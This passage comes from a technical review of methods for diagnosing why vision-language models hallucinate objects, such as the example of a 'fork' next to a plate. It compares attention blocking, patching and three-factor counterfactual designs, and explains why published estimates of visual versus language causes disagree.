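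Their remedy combines the model's usual prediction with a second one based only on the image and the current question. When the earlier conversation contained false descriptions, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 14.96% to 32.84%, and without them accuracy hardly changed. This supports the view that the earlier text caused the errors, though the remedy recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

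Later work on snowballing doesn't always edit the text. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025) reports that hallucinations increase with the length of a video and attributes this to early mistakes that lead to later ones. But a longer video also gives the model more to recognise, so the correlation alone is weak evidence for a snowball effect.

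Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, controlled length more strictly, although they studied counting rather than hallucinated objects. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B a scene of coloured shapes and asked which quarter contained a certain object, then how many objects of a given colour were in that quarter. They wrote the first reply themselves and blocked the model's attention to the image while it answered the second question. When the first reply listed the colours and shapes in the quarter, blocking the image barely reduced accuracy. When the reply had the same number of tokens but listed only the shapes, blocking the image did reduce accuracy. Text can therefore replace the image, but only if it contains the facts needed to answer the question.

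### Why attention to the text is not a language prior

*AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B paid more attention to the preceding text when it was about to name a real object than when it was about to hallucinate one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if strong attention to that text were a sign that a word came from the language prior. The study had the model describe 10,000 MSCOCO images and compared the attention behind 22,015 tokens for real objects with that behind 9,473 tokens for hallucinated ones. In layers 5 to 18, the average earlier caption token received about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much attention before a real object as before a hallucinated one, and the average visual token received 1 to 1.5 times as much.

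Position may account for part of this gap, because the study divides attention on the text by the number of earlier tokens. Suppose the model places 0.20 of its attention on 20 earlier tokens when generating an early word, and 0.30 on 60 earlier tokens when generating a late one. The late word has more total attention on the text, but half as much per token (0.005 against 0.010). Since hallucinated words come later on average, position alone could produce a twofold difference between them and real ones.

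The results of *AdaIAT* are harder to explain this way. When attention to the earlier text falls below a threshold, the method increases it by an amount that varies by attention head. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRₛ by 35.8% and its CHAIRᵢ by 37.1%. If attention to the text mainly carried the language prior, increasing it should have produced more hallucinations. The increase also takes attention away from other tokens, so the result doesn't show exactly what helped, but it is strong evidence against treating attention to the text as a sign of hallucination.

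Attending to its own text can help a model. An accurate description contains facts about the scene, and providing one in the conversation experiment raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 71% to 89%. The model also needs its earlier text to avoid repeating itself. Zhong, He and colleagues show a caption in which a method that boosts attention to the image made the model describe the same clock tower repeatedly.

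In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) measured attention in InternVL2-76B as it described 80 images. The words of the prompt made up less than 5% of the tokens but received more than 60% of the attention. "Describe the image" contains no information about any particular photograph, so its wording can't explain the attention it receives. The internal vectors at those positions, however, contain information about the image.

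### How earlier words relay the image

In each layer, the vector at a word's position takes in information from the tokens it attends to, including the visual tokens. By the upper layers, the vector for "knife" may also contain details that the caption doesn't mention, such as the glint beside the plate or the shape of the napkin. When the model later writes "fork", it can use those details from the position of "knife" without attending to the image again.

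The preceding text therefore influences the model both through its words and through the image information their vectors have picked up from the visual tokens. Replacing "knife" with "wall" changes the word, and the new position may also collect information from another part of the photograph. The fall from 0.42 to 0.06 in the invented example shows that the mention of the knife mattered, but not whether "fork" followed from the word "knife" or from details of a misread napkin carried in that word's vector.

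In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) showed that text positions can hold enough information about an image to identify the object in it. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise, but replaced the vectors at the question's words with those from a run with a real photograph. The model then named the photographed object correctly in 81.9% of cases, compared with 9.6% without an image. The question was the same for every object, so the information must have come through the inserted vectors.

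Osaka and colleagues found a related effect in text the model had partly written. They replayed the same first 64 tokens of an answer twice. The question tokens could attend to the image in the first run but not in the second. From the 65th token on, the model had no direct access to the image in either run. When the replayed answer had been written under normal conditions, losing this access lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points in the first run and 14 in the second. The visible words were identical in both runs, so wording can't explain the difference.

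The same study replaced the stored image information with that of a scene in which some objects had different colours. Replacing it before the model had written the colours it needed moved its answers towards the count for the other scene. Replacing it afterwards caused no clear shift. This fits the idea that the model uses a fact it has written instead of the image, although it may also have settled on its answer by then. If captions work in a similar way, a wrong "knife" could keep influencing later words even when the image offers better evidence.

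### Blocking attention from text to image

Wording and relayed content come apart when the words stay the same but their positions can no longer attend to the image. Kaduri and colleagues do this by adding a mask to the attention scores:

attention = softmax(scores + mask)

The mask is −∞ for each blocked pair of positions and 0 for the others. A blocked pair gets a weight of exactly zero, and the remaining weights again add up to 1.

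Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, used such a mask to separate the paths in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Image information can reach an output word directly, or it can pass into the prompt's words and reach the output from there. They closed the direct path for every output token and left the one through the prompt open:

| Measure | Normal | Output cannot attend to the image |
|---|---|---|
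| POPE accuracy, random questions | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| POPE accuracy, popular | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial | 80.9% | 79.7% |
| CHAIRₛ | 52.2% | 62.4% |
| CHAIRᵢ | 14.6% | 32.4% |

The yes/no answers hardly changed. A language prior alone could not give 79.7% accuracy on the adversarial questions, so the image information must have reached the answer through the question. The apparent influence of text on text was therefore largely an indirect influence of the image.

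When the output words had access to the image only through the prompt, the hallucinated share of object mentions in captions more than doubled. This suggests that the output words normally need direct access to the image for the model to describe a whole image accurately. Kaduri and colleagues found something similar when they blocked direct access in InternVL2 and compared the objects in its descriptions before and after. The two sets of objects agreed with an F1 score of 0.4, about half of what the comparison could reach in practice.

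Qian and colleagues also ranked attention heads by how strongly they favour hallucinated over real words through the text. The rankings from two sets of yes/no questions had a correlation of 0.82, but it fell to 0.12 when they turned the questions into multiple choice. Heads found with POPE's yes/no questions are therefore a poor guide to the text's influence in captions. Switching off the most harmful text heads and strengthening helpful text and image heads cut CHAIRᵢ from 14.6% to 7.2%. Since this changed text and image heads together, it doesn't show how much of the hallucination came from the text.

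Their block covers all output words together, so it can't separate image information that comes through earlier caption words from what the model reads directly from the image as it chooses the next word. Testing a single suspect word requires a narrower block that stops the earlier caption words from attending to the image but leaves the last position open. In the example, that position is the "a" before "fork". The model also has to process the whole text again under the block, because vectors saved from the first run already contain image information.

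Combined with the neutral replacement, this gives four runs. Here are two possible outcomes for "fork", with invented probabilities:

| Suspect mention | Earlier caption words can attend to the image | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "with a knife beside it" | Yes | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| "with a knife beside it" | No | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| "with a wall behind it" | Yes | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "with a wall behind it" | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

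The text edit alone gives the same result in both cases. In the first, "knife" is enough to produce "fork" even when its position has no direct access to the image, so the wording causes the error. In the second, "knife" has little effect without the image content collected at its position, so the misread napkin is again a plausible cause.

Some image information can still reach "knife" through the prompt, so Case 1 doesn't prove that the wording alone produced the word. Blocking the prompt's attention to the image as well would close that path, but it may break the model. When Kaduri and colleagues stopped only the prompt's words from attending to the image, InternVL2 no longer produced meaningful descriptions, and the agreement score fell to zero.

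A small effect from blocking a path is also ambiguous. It shows that the model can manage without the path, but the model may have used it in the original run and switched to another only when it was blocked. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to the image, Qwen3-VL-4B recognised objects in photographs as well as before. Yet the model normally does use that path, since 96.7% of its answers still followed the visual tokens when they left the path open and inserted question vectors from a run with a different photograph.

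Exchanging vectors, known as patching, comes closer to the second question. For "fork", a diagnostician could smooth the napkin's edge in a copy of the photograph and run the model on the copy with exactly the same preceding text. The vectors of the earlier caption words from that run then replace those in the original run. The wording is the same in both, so any change in the probability comes from image content that those words relay. Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.42 with the original photograph, 0.07 with the copy, and 0.14 after the exchange:

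(0.42 − 0.14) / (0.42 − 0.07) = 0.80

The exchange reproduces 80% of the effect of smoothing the napkin. This measure adapts the score used by Salazar and colleagues, whose experiments cover single-token answers to questions about objects and positions. No one has yet tested whether it works as well for a hallucinated word late in a caption.

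## Combining the tests into a verdict

Each test so far changes only one factor at a time. If a word appears only when two factors are both present, removing either one removes the word, so the two tests give different causes. Testing every combination of the suspected causes avoids this problem.

### Eight runs for one word

Suppose a photograph shows a plate of food and a napkin but no cutlery, and the model writes "The photo shows a knife and a fork". A diagnostician can switch three suspected causes of "fork" on or off:

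- **E, the ambiguous region:** the napkin's edge is visible, or smoothed away.
- **C, the companion object:** the plate is visible, or replaced with a book.
- **T, the suspect text:** the preceding text reads "The photo shows a knife and a", or "The photo shows a wall and a".

Four versions of the photograph and two of the text give eight runs. Each run uses teacher forcing and records the log-odds of "fork". Log-odds above 0 mean a probability above 50%, which guarantees that "fork" is the most likely next token. A word can also win with less, but in this invented example it appears only above 0:

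| Switched on | Log-odds of "fork" | Probability | Does "fork" appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 2% | No |
| E | −3.5 | 3% | No |
| C | −3.0 | 5% | No |
| T | −1.0 | 27% | No |
| E and C | −2.5 | 8% | No |
| E and T | −0.5 | 38% | No |
| C and T | +1.0 | 73% | Yes |
| E, C and T (original) | +1.5 | 82% | Yes |

Editing only the text makes "fork" disappear, which on its own would suggest that the preceding text caused it. Replacing only the plate also makes the word disappear, which would suggest co-occurrence instead. Replacing the whole photograph removes E and C together, and "fork" disappears again, apparently because of the image. Only the napkin seems to have no effect, since "fork" still appears without it.

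### Shares and interaction

Shapley values can also divide the rise in the score among these three causes, by averaging what each one adds over the six possible orders of switching them on. T adds 3 if it comes before C and 4 if it comes after, an average of 3.5. C adds 1 if it comes before T and 2 if it comes after, an average of 1.5. E always adds 0.5. The three values sum to 5.5, the full rise from −4 to +1.5, so T accounts for 64% of it, C for 27% and E for 9%.

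The interaction between two causes is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For C and T, starting from the run with everything off:

interaction = (joint effect) − (effect of C) − (effect of T) = 5 − 1 − 3 = +1

The plate and the word "knife" together raise the log-odds by 1 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values split this extra 1 equally between C and T, so you can't see it from the shares alone.

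Two causes can both be necessary even without an interaction. Without the extra 1, the original run would still reach +0.5, and removing either the plate or the knife would still push "fork" below 0. The deletions therefore show whether the word needed both causes, since the interaction only measures whether they amplify each other.

A negative interaction often means that either cause alone has nearly the same effect as both together. Suppose C alone raises the value from −4, the same starting point as before, to +1, T alone also raises it to +1, and both together raise it to +1.5. The interaction is 5.5 − 5 − 5 = −4.5. Removing only one cause leaves "fork" in the caption, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither contributes.

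Whether two effects appear to interact also depends on the scale. In probabilities, the napkin and the knife seem to interact by 0.38 − 0.03 − 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.10, but in log-odds their effects add up. An interaction is therefore hard to interpret if its scale isn't reported.

The design also tests whether earlier words relay image content. The model processes each edited photograph from the beginning, so smoothing the napkin also changes the napkin content in the vector for "knife". If "fork" depended on that content, E and T would have a positive interaction, but here their interaction is zero.

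The shares leave out the starting level of −4, which includes the model's default tendency to write "fork".

### Methods that already combine causes

*MultiSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley interaction values between each word of a question and each patch of the image. A positive value means the word and the patch strengthen each other's effect on the answer, and a negative value means one suppresses the other. For one confident wrong answer, the positive interactions were between background words and unrelated patches and did not involve the subject of the question. A map of these values can suggest which word-patch pairs to test.

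*Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines separate direct effects for the image, the text and the two combined. It estimates the image's effect by masking random parts of the picture, and the text's effect by comparing true captions with false ones that a GPT model wrote. For the combined effect, it compares the vision-language model's internal vectors for a black image with those for no image. That comparison never changes the text, so it can't measure an interaction in the sense used here. The formula for the image's "direct" effect also lets the fused image-and-text information change, so the result is a total effect.

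In *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) disturb attention in the image encoder, in the language model, or in both. On VLind-Bench, a test of language priors, only the combined version substantially improved LLaVA-1.5. For Qwen2-VL, changing the language model's attention alone worked about as well as changing both. This suggests that the balance of causes differs between models. The combined version adds the two separate effects, which assumes that they don't interact. Effects do interact in the "fork" example, where removing C and T separately lowers the log-odds by 2 and 4, a total of 6, but removing both lowers them by only 5.

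### From results to a verdict

The table assumes that someone has already checked that the object is absent:

| Pattern in the eight runs | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only removing E deletes the word | Ambiguous or misread region | Crop the region and ask what it shows |
| Only removing C deletes it | Co-occurrence with a visible companion | Repeat with a second substitute |
| Only removing T deletes it | Preceding text | Diagnose the suspect text itself |
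| Removing either of two causes deletes it | Joint cause, both needed | Report both, with their interaction |
| No single removal deletes it, but removing two together does | Joint cause, with backup | Report both, with their interaction |
| It stays likely with all three off | A default of the model, or something else in the scene | Use the same text with an unrelated image |
| A control has as much effect as the removal, or substitutes disagree | Undetermined | Find better edits, or leave it undetermined |

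According to this table, the plate and the word "knife" jointly caused "fork", with most of the support coming from the text. The napkin contributed little, if anything.

Small effects call for caution because almost any change inside a model shifts its probabilities a little. *Focus Matters* (2026) altered the content of tokens that received little attention and measured the log-probability of hallucinated words while keeping the text fixed. The log-probability fell by 0.156 on average with one replacement and by 0.190 with another. A fall of 0.156 would take a probability of 0.40 to about 0.34. The changes were designed to reduce hallucinations, so they aren't neutral controls, but they show how large a shift a modest edit can cause. Smoothing the napkin lowers the log-probability of "fork" by only 0.11. Without a control edit of the same size, the verdict on the napkin's share should be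 "undetermined".

### Cost and access

Diagnosticians often can't run every test, because many commercial models return only text. The run counts below are for one word and include the original run, but not the work of editing images:

| Test | Minimum number of runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the label by eye | None | The image and the caption |
| Image removed, text fixed | 3, with two substitutes | Token probabilities |
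| Region or companion removed, new caption | 3, with one control edit | Text only |
| Region or companion removed, text fixed | 3, with one control edit | Token probabilities |
| Preceding text edited | 4 | Token probabilities |
| Attention map or logit lens | 1 | Internal states |
| Attention blocked, with and without the text edit | 4 | Internal states |
| Vectors exchanged between runs | 3 | Internal states |
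| Three-switch design | 8, or 15 with a second set of substitutes | Token probabilities |

Every test with fixed text also needs a way to supply the model's own preceding text. Pasting a partial caption into the user's prompt isn't quite the same, because the model may treat those words as the user's claim.

The three-switch design takes more computation than any single test, but its eight runs are far fewer than the 2,080 sets of regions that a search like EAGLE scores. A second set of substitutes adds only seven runs because both sets share the run on the original. Making believable edits is harder than doing the extra runs.

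If the model returns only text, repeated sampling can stand in for probabilities. If "fork" appears in 40 of 100 new captions of the original photograph and in 10 of 100 after an edit, the drop is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. But the edit may also have changed the earlier words, so the drop measures the edit's total effect on the caption and can't separate C from T.

*VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a first check that takes less work, for models whose internal states are available. It gives each object word two scores. One measures whether the image tokens contain evidence for that particular object, beyond its fit with the scene. The other measures whether the image supports the word more than the preceding text does. Together, the scores come close to separating E from C, and the image from T. But they are meant to detect hallucinated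 words, and doing that well would not show how well they identify causes.

### Why the published shares disagree

Published estimates range from mostly visual to mostly linguistic. They differ in what they changed, what they counted as a cause, which images they used and which models they tested:

| Study | What it changed | What decided the cause | Images and task | Model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
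| Che and colleagues | Noise over the whole image; five tokens per word zeroed | Whether the word vanished from a new caption | 200 MSCOCO images chosen for reliable hallucinations | LLaVA-1.5 | 80% visual, 8.6% language prior, 11.4% other |
| *Same Attention, Different Truths* | Most attended patches masked | Whether the word vanished from a new caption | 500 random MSCOCO images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Visual to contextual, about 2:1 |
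| *NoLan* | Image removed | How similar the output stayed | POPE, random yes/no questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mostly language |
| Shen and colleagues | Noise over the image, text fixed | How far the word's probability fell | 500 image descriptions | Fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mostly language |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grey image | Which score predicted the errors better | Yes/no questions about attributes | Three models | Mostly visual |

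The first two rows treat the text very differently from the fourth. If the model writes a new caption after an image edit and "knife" no longer appears, the influence of "knife" on "fork" counts as visual, whereas it counts as language if the text is held fixed. Neither choice is wrong, but the resulting shares measure different things.

The three tests define the causes differently, so they give the invented "fork" three different labels, even though the model's response to any given combination of causes is the same in each test. Heavy noise hides the napkin and the plate, and if the new caption also drops "knife", the log-odds of "fork" fall to −4. By Che and colleagues' rule, the cause is then visual bias. If the model's attention was on the napkin, *Same Attention, Different Truths* would call the cause a contextual prior, because masking the napkin leaves the log-odds at +1 as long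 as the preceding text stays the same. In the no-image test from *MLLM Can See?*, "fork" still has a 27% probability, so it must be among the candidates that share 90% of the probability and would count towards the language prior.

The visual categories also combine E with C, so a large visual share doesn't mean that better eyesight would fix most errors.

*When Prompts Override Vision* defines causes by the type of question. Its benchmark, HalluScope, classifies wrong answers about absent objects as failures of perception if the objects are unrelated to the scene, and as reliance on co-occurrence if they suit it. This classification is useful for comparing models, but it assigns the cause before the model answers. A model that mistakes a stool beside a table for a chair would count as relying on co-occurrence, even if the error came from misperceiving the stool.

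### The best case for each reading

The best argument for the 80% estimate is that noise in the image removed most of the original hallucinated objects, when it should have left errors from the language prior in place or made them more likely. Zeroing a few visual tokens often removed these objects too. Such small changes to the image would be unlikely to matter so often if the language prior alone caused the errors. But this is stronger evidence that the hallucinated words depend on the image, including the plate, than that the model misread the image. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a word that disappears when the image changes as evidence only that the model is sensitive to the image.

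Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that language priors better explain hallucinations in long descriptions, while short answers depend more on what the model sees. On POPE, a short-answer benchmark, noise, lower resolution and a weaker encoder reduced LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. The drop shows only that poor visual input causes errors. The gain is more relevant to the model's existing errors, which the stronger encoder reduced by about 14% (2.2 of 15.8 percentage points). Those errors include missed objects as well as hallucinated ones.

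Xu, Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning results are stronger. They made tiny changes to images that turned a correct answer into a hallucination, then trained the model to tell the original from the altered copy. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's precision rose from 72.1% to 80.2%. Its recall barely moved, from 91.1% to 90.5%, so the model didn't improve just by saying no more often. With equal numbers of yes and no questions, its false "yes" answers fell from about 35% to 22% of questions about absent objects. The training also included an ordinary text-generation objective, so the language side may have changed too, but this is good evidence that some errors about absent objects start with the image.

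Another of their findings is more ambiguous. The average similarity between image and text vectors was 0.158 for correct answers and −0.122 for hallucinated ones, which they interpret as a failure to align the two. Their hallucinated answers include cases where the model missed an object that was in the image, and a low similarity would be a failure there. But if the text names an absent object, a good encoder should produce a low similarity. The model's "yes" would then contradict the visual evidence, and that favours the language explanation.

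The best argument for the 2:1 split is that it comes from random images and small masks. Masking a few patches leaves most of the scene visible, so a word that disappears is more likely to have depended on those patches. In one case, the model wrote "bowl" for a round, ceramic-looking area, and masking it removed the word. The method also allows for both causes, which makes it more plausible than an account that attributes nearly everything to one.

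The clearest evidence that language caused an error is that the model gives the same wrong answer without the image. In an example from *NoLan*, LLaVA-1.5-13B produced "seven" for a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, whether or not it received the picture. The error is much more likely to come from the fairy tale than from misreading the image. Cho and Kim's results extend the argument to captions, since absent objects stayed ahead at the hallucinated words when the image was removed. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that hallucinations are frequent when attention to the image is low relative to attention to the text. This is weaker evidence, because Zohrabi and colleagues showed that a word's position and repetition can produce such gaps.

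Output length can't explain the whole disagreement, because *NoLan* and *Beyond Language Priors* both tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's short questions and reached opposite conclusions. Both findings can be true, since a better encoder may help a model that also fails to use some of the evidence it already has. Similarly, either a clearer photograph or a different preceding text could remove "fork". Neither study shows that the cause it supports accounts for most hallucinated words.

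### Checking verdicts against known causes

To settle which method is right, researchers could plant a known cause and see which tests detect it. As of 2026, no one seems to have published such a check for the cause labels discussed here. Zhong, Feng and colleagues planted false text in conversations, and Xu and colleagues replaced companion objects in *Causal-HalBench*, but neither study used the planted change to score a diagnostic method.

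Wang and colleagues come closest with *DO-Bench*. They interpret its roughly parallel curves as showing that misleading claims and poor visibility have approximately separable effects. However, parallel curves rule out an interaction only on the scale plotted. If a stronger claim raises errors from 20% to 40% in the full scene and from 5% to 25% in a close-up, the lines are parallel when plotted as error rates. In log-odds, the rises are 0.98 and 1.85, so the claim has almost twice the effect in the close-up. One model, InternVL2.5-4B, also came close to the maximum error rate under the strongest claim, which leaves little room for an interaction to appear.

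The curves cover only objects that were in the image but that the models said were absent. Even if the causes of those errors can be separated, that doesn't show they can be separated when a model mentions a fork that isn't in the image. Scores also depend on how the prompts are worded. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 61.6, 73.1 and 66.4 for robustness to misleading claims across three sets of prompts, although the ranking of models stayed similar.

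Zhou and colleagues build their *ReactBench* tasks around four causes, then sort each model's errors into sub-causes by reading its written reasoning. But every sub-cause falls under the cause its task was designed to test, so this step can't reveal that a task was matched to the wrong cause. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor record of what produced its answer, and asking for that reasoning can change the answer. It lowered Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's accuracy on erased objects by 5.6 percentage points and raised Qwen3.5-9B's by 4.2.

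Researchers could start validating the tests by training two copies of one model, the first on captions that add an umbrella to every picture of a bicycle and the second on the same pictures with accurate captions. If only the first copy then hallucinates umbrellas beside bicycles, a good test should attribute the error to co-occurrence with bicycles. Researchers could also create a visual cause by pasting an umbrella lookalike into the image, or a textual cause by inserting a false mention of an umbrella into the preceding text. Some cases should combine two causes, because single tests are most likely to fail on them.

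Newer models have been tested only partially. *DO-Bench* includes GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but uses only yes/no questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.7 for finding objects in close-ups and 81.5 for resisting misleading claims, well above LLaVA-1.5-7B on both. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* found a shared internal organisation in five models by swapping internal vectors, again using questions about whether an object exists. No published study seems to have repeated the 80% estimate or the 2:1 split on a large model from 2026. Both figures are for LLaVA-1.5, and the differences on *DO-Bench* are large enough that applying these figures to current models is risky.
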